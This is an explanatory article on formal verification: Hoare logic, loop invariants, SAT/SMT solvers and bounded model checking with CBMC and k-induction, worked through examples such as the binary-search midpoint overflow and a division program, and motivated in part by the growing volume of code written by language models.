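# Formal verification of code and plans written by language models

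## What is the difference between testing a program and verifying it?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that a program does what a precise written statement requires of it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) defines it as deriving a mathematical proof of a formal property, against a formal model of a program that runs in some environment. In testing, a tester picks some inputs, runs the program on them and compares the results with the expected ones. A test gives information only about the runs that took place, while a proof covers every run that the model allows, including those nobody thought to try.

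The *state* of a program at a given moment consists of the values in its variables and memory and the point that execution has reached. Running the program moves it from one state to the next. The *input space* is the set of all inputs the program could start with. A *specification* is a precise statement, in logic or in code, of what the program must do or must never do. It often includes a *precondition*, which is what one assumes before a piece of code runs, and a *postcondition*, which is what must hold when the code ends. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that a statement about a program's correctness is really about the computations the program may evoke, although the programmer has only a static text to work with. A tester samples those computations, while someone who verifies the program reasons about them from the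 text.

### The midpoint of two numbers

Binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted array, keeps two positions, low and high, between which the entry must lie. It looks at the position halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeats. The obvious code for the halfway position is

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

Array positions start at zero, so the precondition is 0 ≤ low ≤ high. A reasonable postcondition is low ≤ mid ≤ high.

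Suppose the machine stores each number in 8 bits, with a sign. The 256 possible patterns represent the numbers from −128 to 127, and a sum outside that range wraps around by 256. The program correctly returns 6 for 2 and 10, and 25 for 0 and 50. When low and high are both 100, however, the true sum is 200, which the machine stores as 200 − 256 = −56, and half of that is −28. The postcondition fails, and a search that uses −28 as a position has left the array. Of the 8,256 pairs that satisfy the precondition, 4,096 have a sum above 127 and so give a negative midpoint. Tests written by hand miss these pairs because people tend to choose small numbers.

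Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported the same error in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke someone's program. Java's integers have 32 bits, so the search fails only on arrays of about a billion elements or more. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same error for two decades, although Bentley had both tested the program and proved it correct. His proof was in effect about a slightly different program, because it assumed that the line computing the midpoint always gives the average of the two numbers, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of 32-bit ones.

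Trying every input proves a function correct if the inputs are finite in number, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The 8-bit midpoint function, for example, has only 65,536 pairs of inputs. Dijkstra's (1970) claim in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is therefore too strong if taken literally, but trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get larger. Dijkstra's own example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 products on his university's machine would have taken more than 10,000 years. Two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years.

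Dijkstra concluded that one has to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. One of Bloch's repairs to the midpoint calculation is to compute low + (high − low) / 2. If 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits in the available bits. Half the difference is no larger than the whole, so adding it to low gives a number between low and high. This argument covers every pair that meets the precondition, in 64-bit arithmetic as well as 8-bit. It does depend on that precondition. With low = −100 and high = 100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the difference overflows and the repaired function returns −128, whereas the original returns the correct answer, 0.

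### What a successful check can claim

When a program is described as "verified", it helps to know which claim the tool checked, because it may be only that the program does not crash or access memory outside its bounds. The 8-bit midpoint function meets this standard on every input, since it does not crash even when the sum wraps and the result is wrong. The failure occurs in the search, when it reads the array at position −28. Java then throws an exception, while in C, as Bloch notes, the results are unpredictable.

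A more informative claim is that a property such as low ≤ mid ≤ high holds. Someone has to write the property down first, and the check covers only that property.

Users usually want the program to do the whole task, which is much harder to specify. A function that always returned low would satisfy the postcondition above. A binary search built on it would still find the entry, but it would step through the array one position at a time, losing the speed that binary search is meant to provide. For large systems, it may be impossible to write out the task in full. "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct", Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan,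 Lu and colleagues, 2026) states that tools can check code against a given property but cannot determine whether the property reflects what the user intended.

### What a solver answers

Most verifiers translate the program and its specification into a formula and pass it to a solver, rather than constructing an argument like the one above.

A *SAT solver* takes a formula whose variables are each either true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. If so, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns such a choice, called a model. Otherwise it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. With n variables there are 2^n choices, but the solver does not have to try each one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) describes the procedure behind most successful solvers, which picks a value for one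 variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. One contradiction can rule out a vast number of choices at once. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but by 2011 solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

An *SMT solver* extends this to formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is a set of rules for one kind of data, such as arithmetic. De Moura and Bjørner give the example "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first replaces "a ≥ 3" and "a ≥ 5" with two true-or-false variables. Its SAT component then finds that making "a ≥ 3" false and "a ≥ 5" true satisfies the "and", "or" and "not" in the formula. A separate arithmetic component detects that no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds this fact to the formula.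 No assignment of true and false now satisfies the formula, so the original is unsatisfiable.

To check the midpoint function, a verifier gives the solver a description of a failure:

0 ≤ low, and low ≤ high, and mid = (low + high) / 2, and not (low ≤ mid ≤ high)

Any model of this formula is a pair of inputs on which the function breaks its postcondition, for instance 100 and 100. Such a pair is a *counterexample*, the general term for concrete inputs and steps that violate the property being checked. If the formula has no model, the postcondition holds for every pair that the precondition allows. A solver can thus answer a question about 2^128 input pairs without running the function on any of them.

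The outcome depends on what "+" means in the formula. If low and high are unbounded mathematical integers, the formula has no model and the bug goes undetected, as it did in Bentley's proof. De Moura and Bjørner use the midpoint to argue for the theory of bit-vectors, which reproduces the fixed-width arithmetic of real machines. With 32 bits, low = high = 2^30 is a counterexample. The documentation of SBV, a tool by Levent Erkok that connects the programming language Haskell to SMT solvers, includes a runnable version of the experiment. Under the precondition 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the tool reports an overflow in the original function when both inputs equal 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit value, and the computed midpoint is −1. It finds no overflow in two repaired versions and proves, printing "Q.E.D.", that they return the same value as a 64-bit calculation.

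Solvers do not always reach a verdict, and a timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes proofs that stop working or time out after a programmer merely renames an identifier or reorders some assertions.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier is *sound* if it misses no violation, and *complete* if it raises no false alarm. Bertrand Meyer gives these definitions in *Communications of the ACM* and stresses that they make sense only once we have decided what counts as a violation. A tool that treats Java's integers as unbounded is unsound, because it misses the midpoint overflow. A tool that ignores the precondition would report low = high = −100, where the sum wraps to 56 and the midpoint comes out as 28. This is a false alarm, because no binary search passes a negative position. Ordinary testing looks very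 poor on soundness but good on completeness, since a failed test is a real failure if the expected result was right.

Rice's theorem implies that no tool can be both sound and complete for all programs when checking a nontrivial property of their behavior. Achieving only one is easy, since a tool that rejects every program is sound and a tool that accepts every program is complete. Meyer thinks that if a tool must give up one, false alarms do less harm than missed errors. He adds that a tool can produce only a few false alarms in practice, because people stop using it when its useful reports are buried among irrelevant ones.

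GPUVerify, a tool that Donaldson helped build, checks that the thousands of threads in a program for a graphics processor do not interfere with one another through shared memory. Modelling all of them would be infeasible, so the tool examines an arbitrary pair of threads and makes only very loose assumptions about what the others have written. Because the pair is arbitrary, the result covers every pair. However, the tool gives false alarms for programs that are safe only because of the particular values that other threads wrote. Donaldson reports that such programs were a minority and considers the trade-off a good one.

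### Why code from language models revived the subject

For most of its history, formal verification took too much work to use on ordinary software. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel, proved it correct, but Donaldson reports that its 8,700 lines of C needed around 165,000 lines of proof, and that re-verifying one later feature took about a person-year. In the 2010s he moved to fuzzing, which means running a program on many randomly generated inputs, because it found bugs in systems with millions of lines of code and developers fixed them. He now thinks verification may finally scale, because language models have become good at writing proofs and a conventional program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

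The need has grown too, because language models produce code faster than people can review it, and the code can look right while being wrong. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI tools. The volume of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. This is one unusually enthusiastic company, and the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so the study is evidence of less scrutiny more than of worse code. Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that the programs mostly followed the request but often departed from it in some detail,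 such as filtering out records that the user expected to keep. Tests do not reliably catch such departures. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attached formal specifications to real software issues and found that a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that had passed the tests had counterexamples. That figure depends on the quality of the specifications, which an automated pipeline wrote and screened.

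Researchers now check code written by language models with tools from two traditions. Deductive verification goes back to the work of Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare in the late 1960s. Its basic unit is the Hoare triple, the claim that if a precondition holds before the code runs and the code terminates, a postcondition holds afterward. Bounded model checking uses a solver to search all executions up to a fixed length for a violation. Yuan and colleagues describe it as often more automatic and lighter than full deductive proof, and as stronger than ordinary testing, though it proves nothing about executions beyond the bound.

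## How does Hoare logic prove a program correct?

Deductive verification attaches statements to points in a program and proves that each one holds whenever execution reaches its point. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write down assertions that a checker could verify one at a time and that together would imply the correctness of the whole routine. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a formal method for flowcharts. He put a proposition on each arrow and gave each box a *verification condition*, which requires that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true when execution arrives, the proposition on the outgoing arrow is true when execution leaves. If every box meets its condition and the proposition at the entrance is true, then every later proposition is true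 when execution reaches it, including the one at the exit.

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare adapted Floyd's method from flowcharts to program text. Authors now write his triple as {P} S {Q}, where P is the precondition, S the program and Q the postcondition. Each rule of the logic covers one way of building a program from smaller pieces, so a proof has the same structure as the code.

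### The rules

In the table, P, Q and R are statements about the program's variables, S is a piece of code, t is an expression and B is a test.

| Rule | If one has proved | one may conclude | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | (nothing) | {P with t in place of x} x := t {P} | Whatever should be true of x afterwards must be true of t beforehand. |
| Sequence | {P} S1 {R} and {R} S2 {Q} | {P} S1; S2 {Q} | The first piece must end where the second can start. |
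| Conditional | {P and B} S1 {Q} and {P and not B} S2 {Q} | {P} if B then S1 else S2 {Q} | Both branches must reach Q, and each may assume the outcome of the test. |
| Consequence | P implies P′, {P′} S {Q′}, Q′ implies Q | {P} S {Q} | One may assume more at the start and claim less at the end. |
| While | {P and B} S {P} | {P} while B do S {P and not B} | If each pass preserves P, then P still holds when the loop stops, and the test is false. |

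Hoare's 1969 paper has all of these except the conditional, which followed in 1971.

The assignment rule works backwards. Suppose x > 10 should hold after x := x + 3. Replacing x with x + 3 in that condition gives x + 3 > 10, so x must be greater than 7 beforehand. Floyd's version runs forwards and is clumsier, because x then stands for both the old and new values and the rule has to include "some earlier value of x".

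The statement P in the while rule is a *loop invariant*, which means it is true before the loop and after each pass through it. The rule does not depend on the number of passes, so a short proof can cover runs of any length.

### Hoare's division program

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
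    r := r - y; q := q + 1
```

The precondition is x ≥ 0. The postcondition is x = y·q + r and 0 ≤ r < y. Hoare restricted his variables to nonnegative integers. With ordinary integers, the proof has to include r ≥ 0 explicitly, because otherwise q = 5 and r = −2 would count as a correct result of dividing 13 by 3.

The invariant is

x = y·q + r and r ≥ 0

In words, the part of x that the program has already divided and the part left over add up to x, and the leftover part is not negative.

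It has to be true when the loop begins. Working backwards from the invariant, the assignment rule for q := 0 gives x = y·0 + r and r ≥ 0. The rule for r := x turns this into x = y·0 + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is true for any x, and the inequality is the precondition. The sequence and consequence rules then give

{x ≥ 0} r := x; q := 0 {x = y·q + r and r ≥ 0}

Next, each pass must preserve the invariant. Going backwards through q := q + 1 gives x = y·(q + 1) + r and r ≥ 0, and going back through r := r − y gives

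x = y·(q + 1) + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0

The right-hand side of the equation expands to y·q + y + r − y, which simplifies to y·q + r, so this is the same equation that held before the pass. The inequality is equivalent to y ≤ r, which the loop has just tested. The invariant and the test together therefore imply what the pass requires.

The while rule now applies. When the loop stops, the invariant holds and y ≤ r is false, so x = y·q + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y, which is the postcondition. The sequence rule then joins the loop to the two assignments before it. Hoare called his own proof "excessively tedious". It takes twelve numbered lines for a program with four assignments and one loop.

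Dividing 13 by 3 gives these values:

| Moment | q | r | 3·q + r | Is 3 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 13 | 13 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 13 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | yes |
| After pass 4 | 4 | 1 | 13 | no |

Halfway through a pass, the invariant is false. After r has dropped to 10 but before q has risen to 1, the sum is 10. The proof is still valid because the while rule requires the invariant to be true only at the start and end of a pass.

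The proof relies on facts of arithmetic that the rules do not supply. Bentley's midpoint proof went wrong by assuming such a fact, and Hoare had already warned of this problem in his paper. He listed three ways a machine might handle a sum that is too large, gave an axiom for each, and noted that properties derived from an axiom hold only on machines that satisfy it. The division program avoids this problem when y is positive, because neither r nor q ever exceeds x.

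### Loops that never end

The proof does not assume that y is positive. If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so the test 0 ≤ r stays true and the loop runs forever while q grows. The postcondition would require 0 ≤ r < 0, which no number satisfies. The triple is still true because it concerns only runs that end, and no run with y = 0 ends.

This weaker guarantee, *partial correctness*, means that every run that starts with P true and terminates ends with Q true. *Total correctness* also requires every run that starts with P true to terminate. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving termination and said that the triple should be read as holding "provided that the program successfully terminates".

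*Velvet* (Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks partial correctness by default, so it does not check that a program terminates. One example program finds a whole-number square root by counting a variable i upwards. Deleting the line that adds 1 to i makes the loop run forever, but the verifier still accepts the program, and would do so with any postcondition, even "false".

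Proving that a loop terminates requires a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease forever. Turing suggested this in 1949, and Floyd made it precise. The while rule is now usually extended with two premises about an integer expression, often called the *variant*. The variant must never be negative while the invariant holds, and each pass must make it smaller.

For division, the variant is r. The precondition and the invariant must now also include y > 0, which stays true because the program never changes y. The invariant already includes r ≥ 0, and each pass replaces r with r − y, which is smaller because y is positive. Since r starts at x and drops by at least 1 each time, the loop runs at most x times. In the trace above, r takes the values 13, 10, 7, 4 and 1.

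Some termination proofs need more than a single decreasing number. Floyd also allowed pairs, which are compared by their first entries and, if those are equal, by their second. An inner loop can then lower the second entry, and the outer loop can reset it as long as it lowers the first.

### From annotated code to verification conditions

Much of the division proof consisted of substituting expressions into formulas, working from the end of the code to the beginning. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned this into a calculation. The *weakest precondition* of a program S for a desired result R, written wp(S, R), is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate with R true. It is "weakest" in that it rules out no starting state that would have worked. For code without loops, one can compute it from three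 equations, the last of which is Dijkstra's rule narrowed to an ordinary two-way choice whose test always gives an answer:

wp(x := t, R) = R with t in place of x

wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R))

wp(if B then S1 else S2, R) = (B implies wp(S1, R)) and (not B implies wp(S2, R))

Dijkstra used the calculation to find programs as well as to check them. Suppose m should end up as the larger of x and y, so the postcondition R is "m equals x or y, and m ≥ x and m ≥ y". For the assignment m := x, the weakest precondition simplifies to x ≥ y, so the program should test x ≥ y before executing m := x. The same calculation for m := y gives y ≥ x, the condition for the other branch.

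To check a loop-free program S against a precondition P and a postcondition Q, a tool computes wp(S, Q) and uses a solver to determine whether P implies it. Loops are harder. Dijkstra's definition requires a loop to end within some number k of passes with its postcondition true, but k is not known in advance and can depend on the input. Dividing x by 1 through repeated subtraction, for example, takes x passes. Bounded model checkers use a fixed k, as the next section explains, while deductive verifiers use an invariant from the programmer.

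For the division program, the programmer would write the precondition x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the postcondition, the invariant with y > 0 included, and the variant r. The tool cuts the program at the loop and produces four verification conditions:

- Entry: if x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = y·0 + x, x ≥ 0 and y > 0.
- Preservation: if x = y·q + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and y ≤ r, then x = y·(q + 1) + (r − y), r − y ≥ 0 and y > 0.
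- Exit: if x = y·q + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and not y ≤ r, then x = y·q + r and 0 ≤ r < y.
- Termination: if x = y·q + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and y ≤ r, then r − y < r and r ≥ 0.

These formulas are statements about integers and contain no code. If the solver shows that none has a counterexample, the program is totally correct. Floyd foresaw such a tool in 1967, writing that the programmer would need to annotate only the entrances and one arrow in each innermost loop, and that a program could fill in the remaining propositions and try to prove them.

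A tool of this kind can still fail on a correct program with good annotations. Apt and Olderog explain that Hoare's rules never prove a false triple as long as the arithmetic facts used in the proof are true. But the rules cannot prove those facts, and even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1} depends on the fact that 0 ≠ 1. One could add a proof system for arithmetic, but no such system can prove every true statement about addition and multiplication of whole numbers. The best available result, due to Stephen Cook, is that the rules suffice for programs of this simple kind if proofs may assume every true arithmetical statement and the assertion language is expressive enough.

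### The cost of loop invariants

Every step in the last few paragraphs is mechanical except choosing the invariant and variant. Dijkstra thought that designing a conditional had become fairly straightforward, but that a loop still required "the invention" of these two things. Fifty years later, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding invariants as notoriously difficult.

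An invariant can be true but too weak to prove the postcondition. In the division program, r ≥ 0 is true after every pass, but the postcondition does not follow from it because it does not constrain q. Less obviously, a verifier will reject "r ≥ 0 and q ≤ x" as an invariant, even though it is also true after every pass when y is positive. The preservation check covers every state in which the statement and the loop test hold, including states that no run ever reaches. In one such state, x = 5, y = 3, q = 5 and r = 10, and the next pass raises q to 6, which is more than x. Adding the equation x = y·q + r excludes this state, because 3·5 + 10 is 25, not 5. An invariant has to be strong enough to guarantee that it will still hold after the next pass, so programmers often have to add facts that do not appear in the postcondition.

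Sometimes the invariant contains more mathematics than the code. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) shows a program, written by the language model GPT-5, that adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. Each pass through the loop computes the next odd number and adds its fourth power to a running total. The invariant states that after i passes, 15 times the total equals i·(2i − 1)·(2i + 1)·(12i² − 7). Connecting this formula to the one in the postcondition took another 82 lines of proof.

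A suitable invariant always exists if the triple is true and the assertion language is expressive enough. Apt and Olderog describe one that holds in exactly those states from which the rest of the loop either ends with Q true or never ends. But this defines the invariant by what the loop will do, which is what the programmer wanted to find out.

When a proof fails, the programmer also has to work out why. The program may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the solver may have failed to prove a true formula. Gloeckle and colleagues consider this a major drawback of solver-based verification, because a failure gives little guidance on whether or how to change the invariant.

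### Verifiers that use these ideas

Feng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tools. In *auto-active* verifiers, the user annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions, assertions and invariants, and an SMT solver does the proving. In *interactive* provers such as Lean and Rocq, the user builds the proof step by step and the software checks each step. Interactive provers can express far more but take much more work.

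Verifiers commonly check one function at a time. *Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how VeriFast, a tool for C and Rust programs, checks each function in isolation, relying on preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants supplied by the user. When one function calls another, the caller's proof can use the called function's postcondition without looking at its code. Hoare had expected programmers to work like this, using a proven claim about a subroutine as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it.

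Why3 has its own programming language, WhyML, and passes its verification conditions to SMT solvers or, for harder ones, to interactive provers. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre used it to check Floyd's original examples. The first example adds up the array entries a[1] to a[n], and the user adds only four annotations to the code. The precondition is that n is a valid position in the array, and the postcondition is that the result is the sum. The invariant is that i lies between 1 and n + 1 and that the running total s is the sum of the entries before position i. The variant is n − i.

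SPARK applies the same approach to a subset of Ada, a language common in aviation and other safety-critical work, and its proof tool uses Why3 to generate verification conditions. Dafny is a language designed for verification, and its verifier checks termination as well as the postcondition. Verus checks programs written in Rust. Solvers often fail on complicated formulas, so Dafny and Verus users may have to add intermediate assertions or prove helper lemmas, in addition to writing specifications and invariants, until the solver succeeds.

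The Lean-based tools are meant to combine the two families. *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2026) describes Loom, a framework for building verifiers inside Lean. A verifier is itself a program and may contain errors that cause it to accept bad code, so Loom comes with a Lean-checked proof that its verification conditions imply the triple. Velvet, the tool that accepted the endless square-root loop, is built on Loom and verifies Dafny-style programs. Its user can switch to total correctness with one setting and then has to state a variant for each loop. For the faulty square root, Velvet then produces the condition that x + 1 − i decreases, which nobody can prove because i never changes.

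Velvet first tries to prove its verification conditions automatically and leaves any it can't prove to the user as ordinary Lean theorems. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that tests whether a number is not prime by trying possible divisors up to its square root. Velvet generated 15 verification conditions and proved 14 of them automatically. The last was the fact that a number above 1 is prime exactly when no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Lean's mathematical library already contains this fact, so the manual part of the proof took nine lines in the developers' own evaluation.

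That evaluation also compared Velvet with Dafny on 27 small programs. Both tools verified 21 automatically and needed manual proofs for the same six. Velvet took 3.67 times as long on average, though it finished all but two programs in under three seconds. The developers chose the programs, which averaged only 23 lines, so the results are weak evidence about large systems. Velvet cannot yet handle programs that depend on several references to the same changeable data, such as doubly linked lists. Dafny and Why3 are built to model such programs.

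About half of the 618 lines in the Velvet versions were specifications, invariants and proofs. On the six harder programs, Velvet's proofs were 4.9 times shorter than Dafny's on average, mainly because Lean's library already contained many of the lemmas. The user had to write the specifications and invariants in both tools, and their length was nearly the same.

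## How does bounded model checking search for errors?

A deductive verifier needs a loop invariant because it reasons about any number of passes through the loop. Bounded model checking needs no invariant because it sets a maximum number of passes and has a solver search every execution within that limit. It developed from *model checking*, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981 for systems with finitely many states, such as circuits and communication protocols. Without requiring anyone to write a proof, a model checker explores the states the system can reach and reports a counterexample if some run violates the property.

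Model checking is difficult because a system can have so many states. A circuit with n bits of memory can have 2^n of them, so 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. From around 1990, *symbolic* model checkers represented whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact form of true-or-false formulas, instead of listing states one by one. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues reported in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* that such tools could handle more than 10^20 states, but that on larger designs the diagrams needed more memory than was available.

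They proposed using a SAT solver instead. One picks a length k and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of that length exists. If the property is that the system never enters a bad state, the formula for all runs of up to k steps is

start(s0) and step(s0, s1) and … and step(s(k−1), sk) and (bad(s0) or … or bad(sk))

Here s0 to sk are successive states, "start" describes the permitted initial states, and "step" describes how one state leads to the next. If the solver finds no solution, one increases k and tries again. The first counterexample found is therefore as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand.

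Biere and colleagues tested the method on designs chosen because BDDs handle them badly. One was a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, which they checked one output bit at a time. The standard BDD-based tool had not finished the eighth bit after 17 hours, and an improved version ran out of memory on the ninth. One of the SAT-based tools proved all 16 in about 18 minutes. On another circuit, they could show only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 existed, because they did not know how long a counterexample might have to be.

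In a finite system, there is always some number d such that every reachable state can be reached in at most d steps. A search up to length d will therefore find any reachable bad state. But d can be enormous, and the researchers knew of no efficient way to calculate it.

Bounded model checking spread from circuits to software through hardware design. Companies often wrote a quick C prototype of a circuit and tested it heavily before writing the real design in a hardware language such as Verilog. In *Behavioral Consistency of C and Verilog Programs Using Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and Yorav (2003) translated both versions into a single formula that is satisfiable exactly when they disagree. A year later, in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*, Clarke, Kroening and Lerda presented CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, which can also check a C program by itself. It looks for errors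 such as invalid pointers, array accesses out of bounds, and violations of the programmer's own assertions. Thousands of developers have since used it on real software, including the Linux kernel, according to *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023).

### From a program to a formula

CBMC first replaces each function call with the function's body. It then *unrolls* each loop by copying the loop body a fixed number of times and putting each copy inside an "if" with the loop's test, so that a run can still leave the loop early. The resulting code never jumps backwards, so each statement executes at most once.

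The next step is to turn assignments into equations. The assignment x = x + 1 makes sense as an instruction, but as an equation it has no solution. CBMC therefore gives x a new name each time the program assigns to it, and the assignment becomes x1 = x0 + 1. This is *static single assignment* form. Clarke and colleagues give the following example:

```
x = x + y;
if (x != 1) x = 2; else x = x + 1;
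assert(x <= 3);
```

The translation produces constraints C, which describe what the program does, and a property P, which is the assertion:

```
C:  x1 = x0 + y0                // value after the first line
    x2 = 2                      // result of the "if" branch
    x3 = x1 + 1                 // result of the "else" branch
    x4 = (x1 != 1) ? x2 : x3    // final value
P:  x4 <= 3                     // the assertion
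```

The notation "g ? a : b" means a if g is true and b otherwise. The constraints include the results of both branches, and the last line selects one of them. CBMC uses the solver to check whether "C and not P" can be true. In this example it cannot, because x4 is 2 for all inputs.

To use a SAT solver, the tool also has to express every equation in terms of individual bits. According to Cordeiro's *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*, adding two w-bit numbers requires w extra variables and 6w extra conditions, and multiplication and division are much more complicated.

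If "C and not P" is satisfiable, the solver's values for the variables describe a run that violates the assertion, and CBMC prints that run step by step. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate this on a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The solver finds the one input whose negation overflows, −2,147,483,648, in about 4 milliseconds. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run that C describes violates the assertion. Whether C describes all the program's runs depends on the *unwinding bound*, the number of loop passes or recursive calls that the tool explores.

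### A fault that appears on the fourth pass

The division program from the previous section subtracts y from r until r is smaller than y, and counts the subtractions in q. Suppose a programmer has written a version that stops counting at 3:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r - y; if q < 3 then q := q + 1
```

Let x range from 0 to 15 and y from 1 to 15, which gives 240 pairs of inputs. With a bound of three passes, the formula is built from

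```
C:  0 ≤ x ≤ 15,  1 ≤ y ≤ 15,  r0 = x,  q0 = 0
    g1 = (y ≤ r0),  r1 = g1 ? r0 - y : r0,  q1 = (g1 and q0 < 3) ? q0 + 1 : q0
    g2 = (y ≤ r1),  r2 = g2 ? r1 - y : r1,  q2 = (g2 and q1 < 3) ? q1 + 1 : q1
    g3 = (y ≤ r2),  r3 = g3 ? r2 - y : r2,  q3 = (g3 and q2 < 3) ? q2 + 1 : q2
    not (y ≤ r3)
P:  x = y·q3 + r3  and  r3 < y
```

The line "not (y ≤ r3)" restricts the formula to runs that leave the loop after at most three passes. The count is right in all of these runs, so "C and not P" is unsatisfiable and the check succeeds even though the program is faulty. Without any warning, the restriction has removed the 24 pairs that need four or more passes, which are exactly the pairs for which the program gives a wrong answer.

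With a bound of four, the formula gains another line of the same kind and also covers the six pairs that need exactly four passes. For example, the solver can now return x = 13 and y = 3. The program then ends with q = 3 and r = 1, but 3·3 + 1 is 10, not 13.

An *unwinding assertion* detects when the bound is too low to cover every run. After the last copy of the loop body, the tool asserts that the loop's test is false, instead of searching only the runs where it is false. With three passes, this assertion fails because dividing 13 by 3 leaves r = 4 after the third pass, so the test 3 ≤ r is still true. The correct division program also fails the assertion at this bound, so the failure shows only that three passes are too few.

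Fifteen passes are enough for all 240 pairs, because the loop runs at most x times when y is positive. Only 15 divided by 1 needs all fifteen. For the correct program, both the postcondition and the unwinding assertion hold at this bound, which proves total correctness for these inputs, including termination. In CBMC, the user would have to set the bound to 16 because the tool also counts the final check of the loop's test, as the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains.

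If y may be 0, the loop may never end, so the unwinding assertion fails at every bound. A user who keeps raising the bound cannot tell from these failures alone whether the loop is very long or endless. Turning off the unwinding assertions removes the failures, but only because the tool then ignores every run with y = 0.

CBMC once left unwinding assertions off by default. According to its changelog, version 6.0 turned on a set of default checks and added an option to disable unwinding assertions. Another option, for partial loops, lets a run continue past a loop after the last permitted pass, as if the loop had ended. This can expose errors in later code without unrolling a long loop completely, but the CProver manual warns that the resulting counterexample may not exist in the original program. For example, with a bound of three, the correct division program would appear to return q = 3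 and r = 4 for 13 divided by 3.

### From a bounded check to a proof

Many loops have no fixed limit. A server may handle requests indefinitely, and a sorting function may have to accept lists of any length. *k-induction* can sometimes prove a property of such loops by combining bounded checks with an inductive argument. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed methods of this kind for finite state machines in 2000, and other researchers later adapted them to C. ESBMC, a model checker that began as a fork of a 2008 version of CBMC, uses k-induction with SMT solvers. Cordeiro, one of its developers, describes three checks for each value of k:

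- Base case: can the property fail within the first k passes? This is an ordinary bounded check, and if it finds a counterexample, the program is faulty.
- Forward condition: can a run go on for longer than k passes? If not, the base case has already covered every run and the property is proved. This is the same question that an unwinding assertion asks.
- Inductive step: if the property has held for k passes in a row, starting from an arbitrary state, can it fail on the next one? If not, and the base case has also succeeded, the property holds however long the loop runs.

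If the base case finds no error and neither of the other checks succeeds, the algorithm increases k. It returns "unknown" if k reaches a preset limit. *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) explains that the last two checks use loop-free programs, and that if these are correct, so is the original. The solver therefore never processes a loop.

With k = 1, the inductive step is the preservation check from the previous section, applied to the property itself. A larger k can succeed where k = 1 fails. For example, suppose a program sets a to 1 and b to 2 and then swaps them forever, and the property is that a is never 3. With k = 1, the inductive step fails because the state a = 1, b = 3 satisfies the property and the next swap makes a equal to 3. The program can never reach that state, but the inductive step does not exclude unreachable states.

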